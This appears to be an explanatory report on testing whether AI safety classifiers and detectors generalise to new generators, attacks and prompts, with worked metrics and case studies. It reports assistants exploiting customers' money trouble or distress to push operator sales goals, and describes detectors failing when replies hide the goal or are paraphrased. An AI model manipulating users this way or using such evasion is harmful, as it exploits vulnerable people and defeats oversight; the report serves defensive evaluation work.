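# Testing whether safety classifiers generalise to unseen generators, attacks and prompts

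## Safety classifiers and why a good test score may not carry over

A safety classifier is a model that scores content for harm, or for signs of an attack, so that the surrounding system can block or flag it. The content may be a request to a chatbot, the chatbot's reply, an image or a whole conversation. Companies that run large language models (LLMs, the text-generating models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) use safety classifiers because a model's own training to refuse harmful requests sometimes fails, especially against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past that training. Classifiers that look for only one property are called detectors. Magazine editors, for example, use detectors of machine-written text to screen submissions.

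Developers train a safety classifier on examples labelled harmful or harmless, then test it on further examples. The test score measures how well the classifier does on content that resembles its training examples. After release, the content changes as companies replace the models that generate the replies, attackers find new methods, and users make kinds of requests that nobody had collected examples of. The ordinary test cannot show whether the classifier will do as well on this new content.

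### Where the classifier sits

A chatbot's own refusals and its safety classifiers are different protections and need separate testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the protections around GPT-6 Astra as layers: refusals that the model learned in training, classifiers that run alongside it, and offline detection of abuse. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) ran on the model without its production classifiers, so they test only the learned refusals.

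The simplest place for a classifier is in front of the model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an input classifier that labels each prompt safe or unsafe, and scores it for each category of harm, before it reaches the LLM. The application uses this output to decide whether to block the prompt, log it, ask the user for clarification or send it to a human reviewer. A consumer chatbot and a research environment may therefore handle the same prompt differently.

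An input classifier judges a request without knowing what the model will answer. A classifier behind the model has the answer to go on. Often it is a guard model, meaning a language model trained to act as a safety classifier for another model's inputs or outputs. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) sets out one such arrangement formally. For a prompt x and a reply y, the guard model produces a label s, where 1 means safe and 0 means unsafe, and the user receives a response r:

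- r = y, if s = 1
- r = a fixed refusal, if s = 0

Using a language model as the safety classifier adds a second full pass through a model for every reply, which takes too much computation for a phone or other small device.

Some output classifiers check only the reply, so they can miss harmful content written in code words that the prompt set up. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange classifier that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, built to fix this. It first scores the prompt, then keeps scoring the reply batch by batch, using the prompt as context.

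An activation probe does without the text. An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each token it computes long lists of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as its input. In the simplest version that *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes, training produces one list of weights, w. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products to get one number per token, and averages over the n tokens:

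score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe works only with that model, because its weights are fitted to that model's activations.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a cascade in which a probe screens all traffic and passes the exchanges it flags to a stronger stage that uses more compute. The first stage never triggers a refusal by itself, so it can flag a good deal of harmless traffic.

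*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier and simpler design, which checks both the request and the reply. When a student asks for help with a chemistry exercise, for example, the input classifier, itself a language model, receives the message inside a template that describes the classification task and returns a score. If the score is low enough, Claude begins to write. The output classifier then gives a new score at every token, estimating whether the complete reply will be harmful. A single score above the limit stops the reply, even if the rest would have been harmless.

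What the student sees after a stop depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, some flagged requests are rerun on a less capable Claude model, with a notice to the user, while others are blocked outright. The checks cover everything the model takes in, including files and search results, so the student can trigger one with a passage someone else wrote. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a slower check that doesn't stop anything. Claude assesses a conversation just after replying, and the assessment then goes to offline review.

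### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most safety classifiers give each item a score, often between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the item is more likely to be harmful. The system flags items that score above a set threshold. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at 0.5 and tests an input classifier on 1,000 invented prompts, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
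|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 18 | 882 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 18 of 900, or 2%. Lowering the threshold catches more of the ten missed prompts but also flags more harmless ones. A recall figure therefore means little without the FPR at the same threshold.

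Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, so even a 2% false positive rate can mean that most flagged requests are harmless. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, this classifier catches 90 of them and also flags 19,998 harmless ones, more than 200 for each harmful request it catches. Developers who put a classifier in front of the public therefore aim for far lower rates. In several of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds at which the classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This choice is sound as long as real traffic resembles WildChat.

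AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a classifier's performance without depending on a particular threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.45 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

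A system that relies on a classifier can stop working even if the classifier still ranks prompts as well as before. If every score in the example fell by half, as might happen when the classifier is used on an unfamiliar style of writing, the order of the prompts would be the same and the AUROC would still be 0.83. But the highest score for a harmful prompt would now be 0.45, so a threshold of 0.5, which used to catch two of the three harmful prompts, would catch none.

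### What the ordinary test assumes

The usual way to test a classifier is to shuffle the labelled examples, train on one part and test on the rest. The test examples are new to the classifier, which guards against rewarding memorisation, but they come from the same sources as the training examples, in roughly the same proportions.

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses P(X, Y) for the probability of an input X occurring with the correct label Y. A random split is a fair test when P(X, Y) is the same in training and in use. When the two differ, there is a distribution shift, and a low error on the old distribution no longer implies a low error on the new one. Yu and colleagues point out that no model can generalise to data that bear no resemblance to its training data. Even manageable shifts are hard to handle all at once, so it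 makes sense to test which ones a classifier can handle.

For safety classifiers the likely shifts fall into three groups, and the three-tier test takes them one at a time.

The generator, meaning the model that produced the content, can change. For example, an output classifier's harmful training examples might all come from a chatty model that opened its answers with "Sure!". If the company then releases a successor that answers in terse bullet points, the text will look different even though the harm is the same. The problem is more direct for a probe, because a new model has new activations.

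Changes in attacks differ in kind from the other shifts because attackers deliberately look for whatever the classifier handles worst. A classifier may have been trained on thousands of jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules. An attacker whose role-play fails will try something else, perhaps spreading the request over ten messages that each look innocent.

Prompts can also change without anyone intending harm. For example, a classifier trained on short English questions might be deployed in a bank's chatbot, where customers paste in forty-page contracts in Polish. The topics, language and length all differ from the training data, and almost all of these prompts are harmless.

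A provider may also change what it counts as harmful. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier for its Claude Fable 5 model to allow more everyday questions, then retrained the classifier (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). When the rules change some of the correct answers, the affected examples need new labels. The old test score no longer shows how accurate the classifier is under the new rules, even if the classifier generalises well.

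Distribution shift does more damage when it goes unnoticed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, notes that a classifier produces no error signal when its accuracy drops. Someone has to compare its verdicts with correct labels to detect the drop, and in live systems those labels usually do not arrive in real time. The operator may therefore find out days or weeks later.

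### Shortcuts

A safety classifier can also do well on the ordinary test by relying on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to harm. A rule based on such a feature is a "shortcut", which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions.

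Suppose a developer takes all the harmful prompts from one research dataset, whose compilers put the word "Instruction:" at the start of every item. The harmless prompts come from chat logs, where only 1% begin that way. A classifier can learn any feature that separates the two groups, and the prefix separates them almost perfectly. A classifier that checks only for the prefix would have a recall of 100%, an FPR of 1% and an AUROC of 0.995 (counting a tie as half a win). Testing on a random split would not reveal the problem, because the harmful test prompts come from the same dataset and carry the same prefix.

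If 2% of both harmful and harmless prompts in deployment begin with "Instruction:", recall falls to 2%, the FPR doubles to 2%, and the AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. The classifier misses a harmful request typed in lower case and flags a teacher's worksheet that begins with "Instruction:".

Real shortcuts are harder to spot than a prefix. A classifier could rely in the same way on length, spelling, politeness or the favourite phrases of the model that wrote the examples, and these are usually mixed with features that do bear on harm. Researchers have measured such effects in classifiers for prompt attacks. Yu and colleagues describe the general problem as one where part of the input has a stable relation to the label and another part has a relation that varies with the environment. A predictor that relies on the second part will do well in one environment and badly in the next.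 Training on data from a single environment does not favour the stable part.

### Missed harm and false alarms

The worksheet and the lower-case request are opposite errors, and many shifts cause mainly one of them. A new jailbreak lowers the scores of harmful prompts but doesn't affect harmless traffic, so recall falls and the FPR stays the same. The Polish contracts may instead raise the scores of harmless traffic, which would increase the FPR and leave recall unchanged.

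When recall falls, the classifier misses more harmful content, and the people harmed often took no part in the conversation. The person who got the harmful answer has no reason to report it.

False alarms disrupt legitimate use. A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI reports in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that asking Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" was enough to get him moved to a weaker model. OpenAI warns in *Path to Astra* that its extra checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. False alarms can also cost users money, because Anthropic charges for requests that certain categories of classifier, including biology, block before the model has produced any output.

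A classifier's mistake can harm someone other than the person using it. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter whose prospective client ran her sample through several AI detectors. They flagged it as machine-written, though McGraw says she wrote every word. McGraw believes she lost the job because of the result, but the client told NPR that it was not the deciding factor.

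Providers know that catching more misuse can mean more false alarms. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It defends this choice by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, while a false alarm sends the user to a less capable model. Fortune (2026) quotes a warning that users may see more false positives as the company adapts its classifiers to new threats.

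A test needs both harmful and harmless items, because recall is measured only on harmful items and the false positive rate (FPR) only on harmless ones. A collection of new jailbreaks, however large, contains no harmless prompts, so a classifier that flagged every prompt would score 100% recall on it and its false positives would go unmeasured.

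## How the three-tier test is built

The three-tier test starts with a baseline of new examples from the same generators, attacks and prompts as the classifier's training data. Each tier then changes one of these and keeps the other two the same. A final test changes all three together.

| Test | Generators | Attacks | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | familiar | familiar | familiar |
| First tier | new | familiar | familiar |
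| Second tier | familiar | new | familiar |
| Third tier | familiar | familiar | new |
| Combined test | new | new | new |

The first tier tests the classifier on content from a generator that wrote none of the training examples. The second tests it on attacks from an attack space that is absent from the training data. An attack space is the set of inputs that one attack method, or a group of related methods, can produce. The third tier changes the prompt distribution, which is the mix of topics, wordings, languages, lengths and conversation forms in the requests. The first tier doesn't apply to a classifier that checks only what people type, unless a model wrote some of the prompts.

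Published studies use parts of this arrangement under different names and with different numbers of levels; a version for image detectors has five. The tiers are numbered only for convenience. Each is a different kind of shift, and which one reduces performance most depends on the classifier.

### Two earlier designs

Face recognition research had a similar test by 2017. Someone can try to unlock another person's phone by showing its camera a printed photo or a video on a screen, and a detector has to tell such an attack from a live face. The University of Oulu's *OULU-NPU* database contains 4,950 videos of real faces and attacks, recorded with six phones in three sessions with different lighting and backgrounds. The attacks used two printers and two screens. *A Competition on Generalized Software-based Face Presentation Attack Detection in Mobile Scenarios* (Boulkenafet, Komulainen and colleagues,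 2017) compared systems from thirteen teams under four protocols. Protocol I trains and tunes on two sessions and tests on the third. Protocol II trains on attacks from one printer and one screen and tests on attacks from the other printer and screen. Protocol III trains on five phones and tests on the sixth, repeating this for every phone. Protocol IV changes the lighting, the attack equipment and the phone together.

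Four of the systems had the average error rates below, in per cent. Each figure is the average of the share of real faces that the system rejected and the share of attacks that it missed, counting only the kind of attack it handled worst.

| System | New lighting (I) | New printer and screen (II) | New phone (III) | All three (IV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADIANT | 6.9 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 10.0 |
| PML | 10.2 | 7.6 | 15.8 | 37.5 |
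| NWPU | 15.2 | 19.6 | 18.5 | 37.5 |
| SZUCVI | 38.1 | 6.7 | 14.1 | 40.8 |

SZUCVI did far worse with new lighting than with new attacks, and NWPU did somewhat worse with new attacks, so neither shift is harder in general. The results for single changes don't predict the combined result either. For SZUCVI, changing everything was little worse than changing the lighting, while for PML it was worse than the three separate error rates added together. Boulkenafet and colleagues find it much harder to draw general conclusions from Protocol IV, since a bad score could come from any of the changes or from their combination. The single-change protocols also gave more information about the kind of error. New lighting mostly made the systems reject real faces, while new printers and screens mostly made them miss attacks. Part of the lighting result may be an artifact of data collection, because the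 makers recorded every attack in the same laboratory setup.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, divided their data by date instead. They tested classifiers of Android malware on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious. Under the usual random split, two published classifiers had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, and is 1 at best.) When the same classifiers were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, they scored 0.58 and 0.32. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split is likely to put at least one member of each family in the training data, whereas in real use new families keep appearing. A split by date closely resembles deployment, but like the combined test it cannot separate the causes of a drop in score, because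 everything that changed between the years changes at once. Retraining may not solve the problem, since in an extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), even retrained classifiers did not always stay consistent over time.

### From labels to a frozen threshold

The developer first labels each item as harmful or harmless and records which generator and version produced it, which attack family it belongs to (a group of attacks built on the same technique) and where the prompt came from. For example, the developer of an output classifier might have replies from four models, A to D. Some of the prompts are plain requests, some use role-play and some are in cipher, and they include both short English questions and long pasted documents.

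Harmful and harmless items should come from the same groups. If model A wrote most of the harmful replies and model B most of the harmless ones, a classifier can score well by telling A from B instead of detecting harm. Pendlebury and colleagues reproduced this mistake by taking malicious and harmless apps from different periods. Their two classifiers then scored 0.77 and 0.65, compared with 0.58 and 0.32 on the realistic test. The classifiers may have learned to recognise the period, for example from operating system functions that did not exist when the older apps came out.

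Next the developer chooses what to hold out, in this example model D, the ciphers and the long documents, and removes every item with any of these labels from the training pool. This leaves replies from models A, B and C to short questions, some plain and some in role-play. The developer splits these into a training set, a validation set and a baseline test.

The developer builds the tiers from the removed items. The first tier uses D's replies to short questions, plain or in role-play. In the second, A, B and C answer short questions in cipher, and in the third they answer long documents without ciphers. In the combined test, D answers long documents in cipher. The three combinations with two changes, such as D answering short questions in cipher, remain unused and can help later to find out which pair of changes caused a bad combined result. The harmless cipher items might be puzzles or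 coded birthday greetings.

After training, the developer sets the threshold on the validation part. If the aim is an FPR of 1% and the validation part contains 10,000 harmless items, the threshold goes between the 100th and 101st highest of their scores. The developer then freezes it, using the same threshold in the baseline test, the tiers and the combined test. The baseline test needs separate items because a threshold chosen on the validation items will fit them slightly too well.

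Freezing the threshold tests the classifier as an operator would first use it on new content, before there are correct labels for choosing a better threshold. Setting a new threshold in each tier would instead measure how well the classifier could do once someone had collected and labelled examples of that content. That can be worth knowing, but the figure needs its own name.

Boulkenafet and colleagues set each system's threshold so that it missed attacks and rejected real faces equally often on development videos recorded under the training conditions, and kept it fixed for testing. At that threshold, the NWPU system made no errors on the development videos in any of the four protocols, but its average error on the test videos ranged from 15.2% to 37.5%.

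### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is the baseline score minus the score in a tier, on the same measure. With t for the frozen threshold, the three gaps are:

- recall gap = baseline recall at t − tier recall at t
- FPR gap = baseline FPR at t − tier FPR at t
- AUROC gap = baseline AUROC − tier AUROC

A positive gap in recall or AUROC means that the classifier does worse in the tier. A negative gap in FPR also means that it does worse, because it raises more false alarms.

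The following results for a classifier are invented. The last three columns are calculated from its recall and FPR for 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| Test | Recall | FPR | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| First tier | 88% | 1% | 880 | 9,990 | 8.1% |
| Second tier | 60% | 1% | 600 | 9,990 | 5.7% |
| Third tier | 93% | 6% | 930 | 59,940 | 1.5% |

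The recall gap is large in the second tier, at 35 percentage points, and only 2 points in the third. But the third tier's FPR gap is −5 points, which means almost 50,000 more false alarms in every million inputs. About one in 12 flagged items would be harmful under baseline conditions, compared with about one in 65 with the new prompts.

A developer who looked only at AUROC could easily overlook this. If the harmful and harmless scores both follow bell curves of the same width, the rates in the table correspond to an AUROC of 0.998 in the baseline and 0.984 in the third tier. Only 5% of the harmless items have newly crossed the threshold, and most harmful items still score above them, so nearly all harmful-harmless pairs remain in the right order. But false alarms at the frozen threshold have increased sixfold. Under the same assumption, even the second tier, where the classifier misses 40%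 of the harmful items, would have an AUROC of 0.966.

Precision, unlike recall and FPR, depends on how rare harmful inputs are. If the developer ran the third tier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, the same classifier at the same threshold would have a precision of 94% instead of 1.5%. Pendlebury and colleagues traced one published F1 score of up to 0.99 to test data that were 86% malware, although they put the real share among Android apps at about 10%. They therefore require a realistic share of malware in any test set.

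### What a gap can mean

A gap may mean that the classifier is unprepared for new content, but it may also come from how the developer chose and prepared the data.

Changing one factor while keeping the other two fixed takes some effort. Downloading a dataset of replies from a new model is the quickest way to get a first tier, but its compilers will have used their own prompts, so the prompts change along with the generator. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, avoided this by generating the texts themselves. They used seven models, six ways of prompting and source texts from four domains, such as news and product reviews, and generated 3,000 texts for each of the 168 combinations. They trained a separate detector on each combination. To test the effect of a new model, they changed only the model and kept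 the domain and the way of prompting fixed.

How much to hold out depends on what the developer wants to know. Three of the seven models in that study are Qwen models of different sizes. If a detector is trained on the two larger ones and tested on the smallest, the generator is new but probably writes much like the other two. A developer who wants to know whether the classifier will still work after a model's next update can hold out a single version, but one who wants to make a claim about other companies' models has to hold out a whole family. Similar attacks raise the same problem. Pendlebury and colleagues warn that a single variant of a malware family in the training data may be enough for a classifier to identify many others. Twenty rewordings of one role-play prompt are also variants, so training on fifteen and testing on the other five does not count as a second-tier test.

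The developer also has to choose between holding out a fixed set of groups and using leave-one-out. A fixed split needs only one round of training, and other developers can test their classifiers on the same split, but the result depends on which groups were held out. In leave-one-out, the developer trains on all groups but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for every group, so seven generators require seven rounds of training. The developer then learns how much the results vary between groups, which can be a great deal. In the leave-one-phone-out protocol, one face-spoofing system, Massy HNU, missed 19.3% of attacks on average, with a standard deviation of 26.5 points across the six phones, so it must have missed far more than the average on at least one phone. Yu and colleagues note that some benchmarks concentrate on the average over all groups and others on the worst group.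 For the second tier the worst group matters most, since attackers can choose the method that works best.

Leave-one-out is less realistic when the groups follow one another in time. When an older generator is left out, the classifier trains on successors that did not exist when that generator was new. This makes the test easier. In the malware study by Pendlebury and colleagues, the two classifiers had F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.49 on apps older than the training data, compared with 0.58 and 0.32 on newer apps.

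Even a clean gap has two possible explanations. In the invented example, recall falls from 95% in the baseline to 88% on a new generator. The classifier may be unprepared for that generator, or the generator's harmful replies may be harder for any classifier to recognise, perhaps because they are vaguer. To separate the two, the developer can train a second classifier, a matched control, on data that include the new generator, keeping the total number of training examples, the rule for setting the threshold and the test items the same. If the control reaches 94%, almost the whole gap comes from unfamiliarity, whereas if it reaches only 89%, most of the gap comes from the difficulty of the replies.

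The training sets have to be the same size because a classifier with more training examples may do better for that reason alone. In OULU-NPU, Protocol III uses 1,500 training videos in each round and Protocol IV uses 600, so part of Protocol IV's higher error may come from its smaller training set.

Near-duplicates of training items can distort the gap in either direction. In the baseline set they raise the baseline score and make the gap too wide, while in one of the tiers they make it too narrow. They arise easily because developers often give the same question to several models or wrap it in several attacks. Developers can prevent this by dividing the underlying questions first and generating the attacks and replies afterwards, so that no question appears in both the training and test data. OULU-NPU similarly divides the 55 people in its videos among the training, development and test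 sets.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, corrected a similar fault in a standard set of handwritten digits. The images are divided into groups, called domains, that each show digits at a different angle. Earlier researchers had made every domain by rotating the same 1,000 digits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard this as leaking test data, so they gave each domain its own digits.

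Their main concern was a less obvious leak. Developers usually train many versions of a classifier with different settings, such as the learning rate, and keep the best one. If they pick the version that scores best on the held-out group, that group is no longer unseen, even though none of its examples were in the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing the settings, using nine training methods and seven image datasets. The table gives some of their accuracies in per cent. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training examples, while invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to help with unfamiliar domains. In the coloured-digit dataset, the relation between image and label differs between domains.

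| Settings chosen by accuracy on | Ordinary training, all seven datasets | Ordinary training, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare examples from the training domains | 67.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| The test domain itself | 68.9 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Choosing settings on the test domain, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call "oracle" selection, adds about two points on average. They do not consider it a valid way to run a benchmark, and the coloured digits show how misleading it can be. IRM is no better than ordinary training on them when settings are chosen on spare training examples, but it leads by almost 12 points when settings are chosen on the test domain. It gained that lead even though each method was limited to 20 evaluations on the test domain.

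A developer of a safety classifier should therefore choose everything, including the threshold, on the validation part or on another held-out group that is in none of the tiers. If the developer adds training examples to fix failures on the second tier and then runs that tier again, it has become validation data. Yu and colleagues identify pretraining as another possible source of leaks. A guard model starts as a general language model, which may have learned from web pages that contain the held-out prompts.

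### Checking that a tier is really different

A tier may be less new than its label suggests. Prompts from a second website can resemble those from the first so closely that the third tier is only another baseline, and a gap of zero would then mean very little. The developer can check this with a second classifier that has nothing to do with harm. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) sets out the method:

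1. Take equal numbers of items from the two sources, here the training data and the tier, and label them 0 and 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into two parts.
3. Train a classifier on one part to tell the sources apart.
4. Measure its accuracy on the other part.
5. Compute a p-value, the probability of an accuracy at least this high if the sources did not differ.

If the two sources have the same distribution, the accuracy should stay near 50%.

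Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) ran this check on prompts in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They were training language models to refuse harmful requests and wanted to establish that their three test benchmarks differed from the training prompts. They turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and fitted a simple classifier to predict which set the prompt came from. The classifier separated the three benchmarks from the training prompts with AUROCs of 0.964, 0.978 and 0.998, where guessing would give 0.5. They also ran the same procedure on two halves of the training prompts, which gave 0.503. This second run is worth copying because it confirms that the method finds no difference where there is none.

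A high AUROC shows that the training and test prompts differ, but not how. The second classifier might be telling them apart by a punctuation habit that has nothing to do with harm. Kumar and colleagues therefore also sorted the prompts by type of harm and found, for instance, that malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the training prompts but 11.8% of the test prompts. An AUROC near 0.5 doesn't prove that the two sets are alike, since they may differ in a way the embeddings don't capture.

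The same check can confirm that a tier has not changed the other factors. In the first tier, the generator is new but the prompts should be of the same kind as in training. A classifier trained to distinguish training prompts from first-tier prompts should therefore score near 0.5, even if another classifier can easily tell the replies apart. If it can tell the prompts apart, the tier has changed both the generator and the prompts, and the developer cannot attribute the gap to the generator alone.

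## A manipulation detector tested under nine shifts

A company that puts an AI assistant on its website writes the assistant's system prompt, standing instructions that the customer doesn't see. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when this prompt contains a sales goal and the customer mentions a weakness. In the paper's example, an airline customer asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, and adds that money is extremely tight. Without a goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When instructed to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as the reason to take the voucher.

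Of the 15 models in the study, 14 pushed the operator's goal and 12 used the customer's distress or money trouble to do so. An outside auditor, such as a consumer-protection body, sees only the conversation, so Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that need no other input. They tested the detectors under nine shifts, which together cover all three tiers.

### How the replies came about

Jiang and colleagues compiled 540 everyday decisions, each with two options, in 12 domains such as travel, health and insurance. They asked each model for its choice 20 times without giving it a goal, and kept the decisions where it clearly preferred one option. They then made the other option the operator's goal, so any push towards the goal went against the model's own advice.

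Every customer message discloses one of four situations: distress, money trouble, little knowledge of the subject, or having nobody to talk to. A matched message states the opposite, for example that money is not an issue. The system prompt has five instruction levels:

- no goal
- overt: get the customer to choose the goal option
- covert: the same, but hide the goal and write like a neutral, balanced adviser
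- policy: the same as overt, with the claim that management and the legal team approved the goal
- incentive: the same as overt, with 100 points for success and an instruction to think about what the customer wants and fears

The models produced 619,600 replies. Two other language models judged whether each reply pushed the goal and whether it exploited the customer's situation by using it as a reason or as pressure. Comforting an anxious customer doesn't count as exploitation. The judges agreed less about exploitation than about pushing (0.60 against 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The detectors' training and test sets contain only replies on which both judges agreed. On 252 replies that two human annotators labelled identically, the judges' labels matched theirs 96% of the time. Leaving out the disputed replies makes the labels more reliable,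 but it probably makes the test easier than classifying real traffic.

When a reply pushes an option, the exploitation detector checks whether the push exploits the customer's situation, and the attribution detector checks whether it comes from an operator's goal. An auditor needs both because models sometimes push an option without being told to. The nine open-source models pushed the "goal" option in 13.9% of replies even when the system prompt contained no goal.

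Both detectors are small language models fine-tuned on overt replies from the nine open-source models. An auditor could generate such replies too. No decision appears in both the training and test data. Harmful and harmless examples are balanced within each combination of decision, situation, model and message type, so a classifier given only the customer's message scored exactly 50%.

The customer's message still matters in combination with the reply. An offer of monthly instalments may be ordinary information for one customer but pressure on another who has just mentioned being short of money. To test this, Jiang and colleagues replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite and had the judges label the exchange again. Where the label flipped, a detector given only the reply performed at chance, while one given both was right 96.1% of the time. Many of the altered exchanges read unnaturally,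 but the second detector's accuracy was still 93.7% on those the judges found natural. The advantage was smaller on the ordinary test, where the better of two language models was 83.0% accurate with both message and reply, compared with 79.3% from the reply alone. The message made almost no difference to attribution, so in the shift tests the attribution detector used only the reply, while the exploitation detector used both.

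### Exploitation under the nine shifts

The table gives the exploitation detector's AUROC in per cent, alongside the baseline that Jiang and colleagues matched to each shift. They don't sort the shifts into tiers, so the tiers in the first column are an interpretation.

| Tier | What is new | Baseline | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Six closed-source models | 88.6 | 91.7 |
| First | A model family left out of training | 68.7 | 67.3 |
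| First or second | Replies paraphrased by another model | 86.7 | 85.4 |
| Second | Two hiding styles: caring friend, plain facts | 87.9 | 86.5, 90.6 |
| Third | Covert, policy and incentive levels | 88.6 | 88.1 to 89.4 |
| Third | A privacy rule against repeating personal details | 88.4 | 89.1 |
| Third | A subject domain left out of training | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| Third | New phrasings of the disclosure | 88.4 | 82.2 |
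| Third | A vulnerability left out of training | 84.0 | 73.0 |

Several of these assignments are debatable. Instruction levels fit the third tier because they change the prompt behind a reply. But the operator the auditor is investigating writes that prompt. An order to hide the goal behind a neutral tone is as much an attempt at evasion as an order to write like a caring friend, so the covert level could equally be in the second tier. Paraphrasing changes which model wrote the final text, but an operator could also use it to escape detection.

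Across all four goal levels, the AUROC was 88.1% to 89.4% on the open-source models and 90.1% to 92.0% on the closed-source ones. The change of generator may still have hurt detection, despite the higher scores on unseen models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT and Gemini replies are easier to classify than those of the Mistral models in the baseline, which could mask a loss, and there is no control trained on closed-source replies to check for one. The comparison with a left-out family does have a control, but both detectors in it were trained on at most 1,522 replies and score below 70%, so their scores have little room to fall.

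The detector lost 6.2 points when the customer used new phrasings, such as "I'm living paycheck to paycheck" instead of the standard sentence about money being tight. In the paraphrasing test, it lost only 3.2 points even when Jiang and colleagues banned the most predictive stock phrases in the reply, such as "since you" and "given your". This suggests that the detector doesn't depend only on such phrases.

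The largest loss came from leaving out a vulnerability. A detector trained on three of the four situations had an AUROC of 73.0% on the fourth, compared with 84.0% for a control trained on the same number of replies from all four. The loss is 15.6 points when measured against the ordinary 88.6%, but the control shows that 4.6 of those points have other causes, chiefly the smaller training set. The control's score also shows that the replies are not too hard for this kind of detector. The remaining 11 points come from unfamiliarity, and the true effect may be larger because only part of the control's training data concerned the situation in question. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing classifiers under distribution shift, also warns that controls trained on a mixture can underestimate what training purely on the new data would achieve.

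The sales tactics also change with the vulnerability, which may explain the loss. The models mostly promised relief to distressed customers, presented the cost as a saving or an investment to customers with money trouble, and offered to be someone lonely customers could rely on. In that respect, the vulnerability test resembles a second-tier test.

In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) found a worse failure in a similar test. They had models produce ten kinds of covert influence, such as undisclosed product promotion and false claims of consensus, and varied the topic or context in which each appeared. For several kinds, the F1 score of their simple classifiers fell below 0.15 in contexts that were not in the training data. The classifiers also flagged many harmless replies that shared vocabulary or style with manipulative ones. Part of this failure may have come from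 scores shifting across the threshold as a group.

Jiang and colleagues report results under the shifts mainly as AUROC, which doesn't show how well the exploitation detector would perform at a frozen threshold. They do give threshold results, under familiar conditions, for a related detector that screens all replies, whether or not they contain a push. In that test, 9.1% of the replies were exploitative, and the versions given both the message and the reply had a precision of 63% to 65% and a recall of 63% to 67%. Even without a shift, about a third of the flags were wrong and about a third of the exploitative pushes were missed.

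### Hidden goals and the attribution detector

The attribution detector did well on the policy and incentive levels but not on covert replies. Its AUROC fell from 94.9% in the baseline to 61.2% on covert replies from the open-source models and 53.3% on those from the closed-source models. On the two other hiding styles, it scored 88.3% for the caring friend and 48.0% for plain facts, which is no better than guessing.

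A score near 50% can have two very different causes. The text may contain clues that the detector never learned to use, which is a failure to generalise. Or the text may contain no clues at all, in which case no amount of training would help. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, give the second possibility an exact form. They prove a limit on how well any detector can separate two sources of text:

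AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any one set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. If TV is 0, the limit is 0.5, so no detector can do better than guessing.

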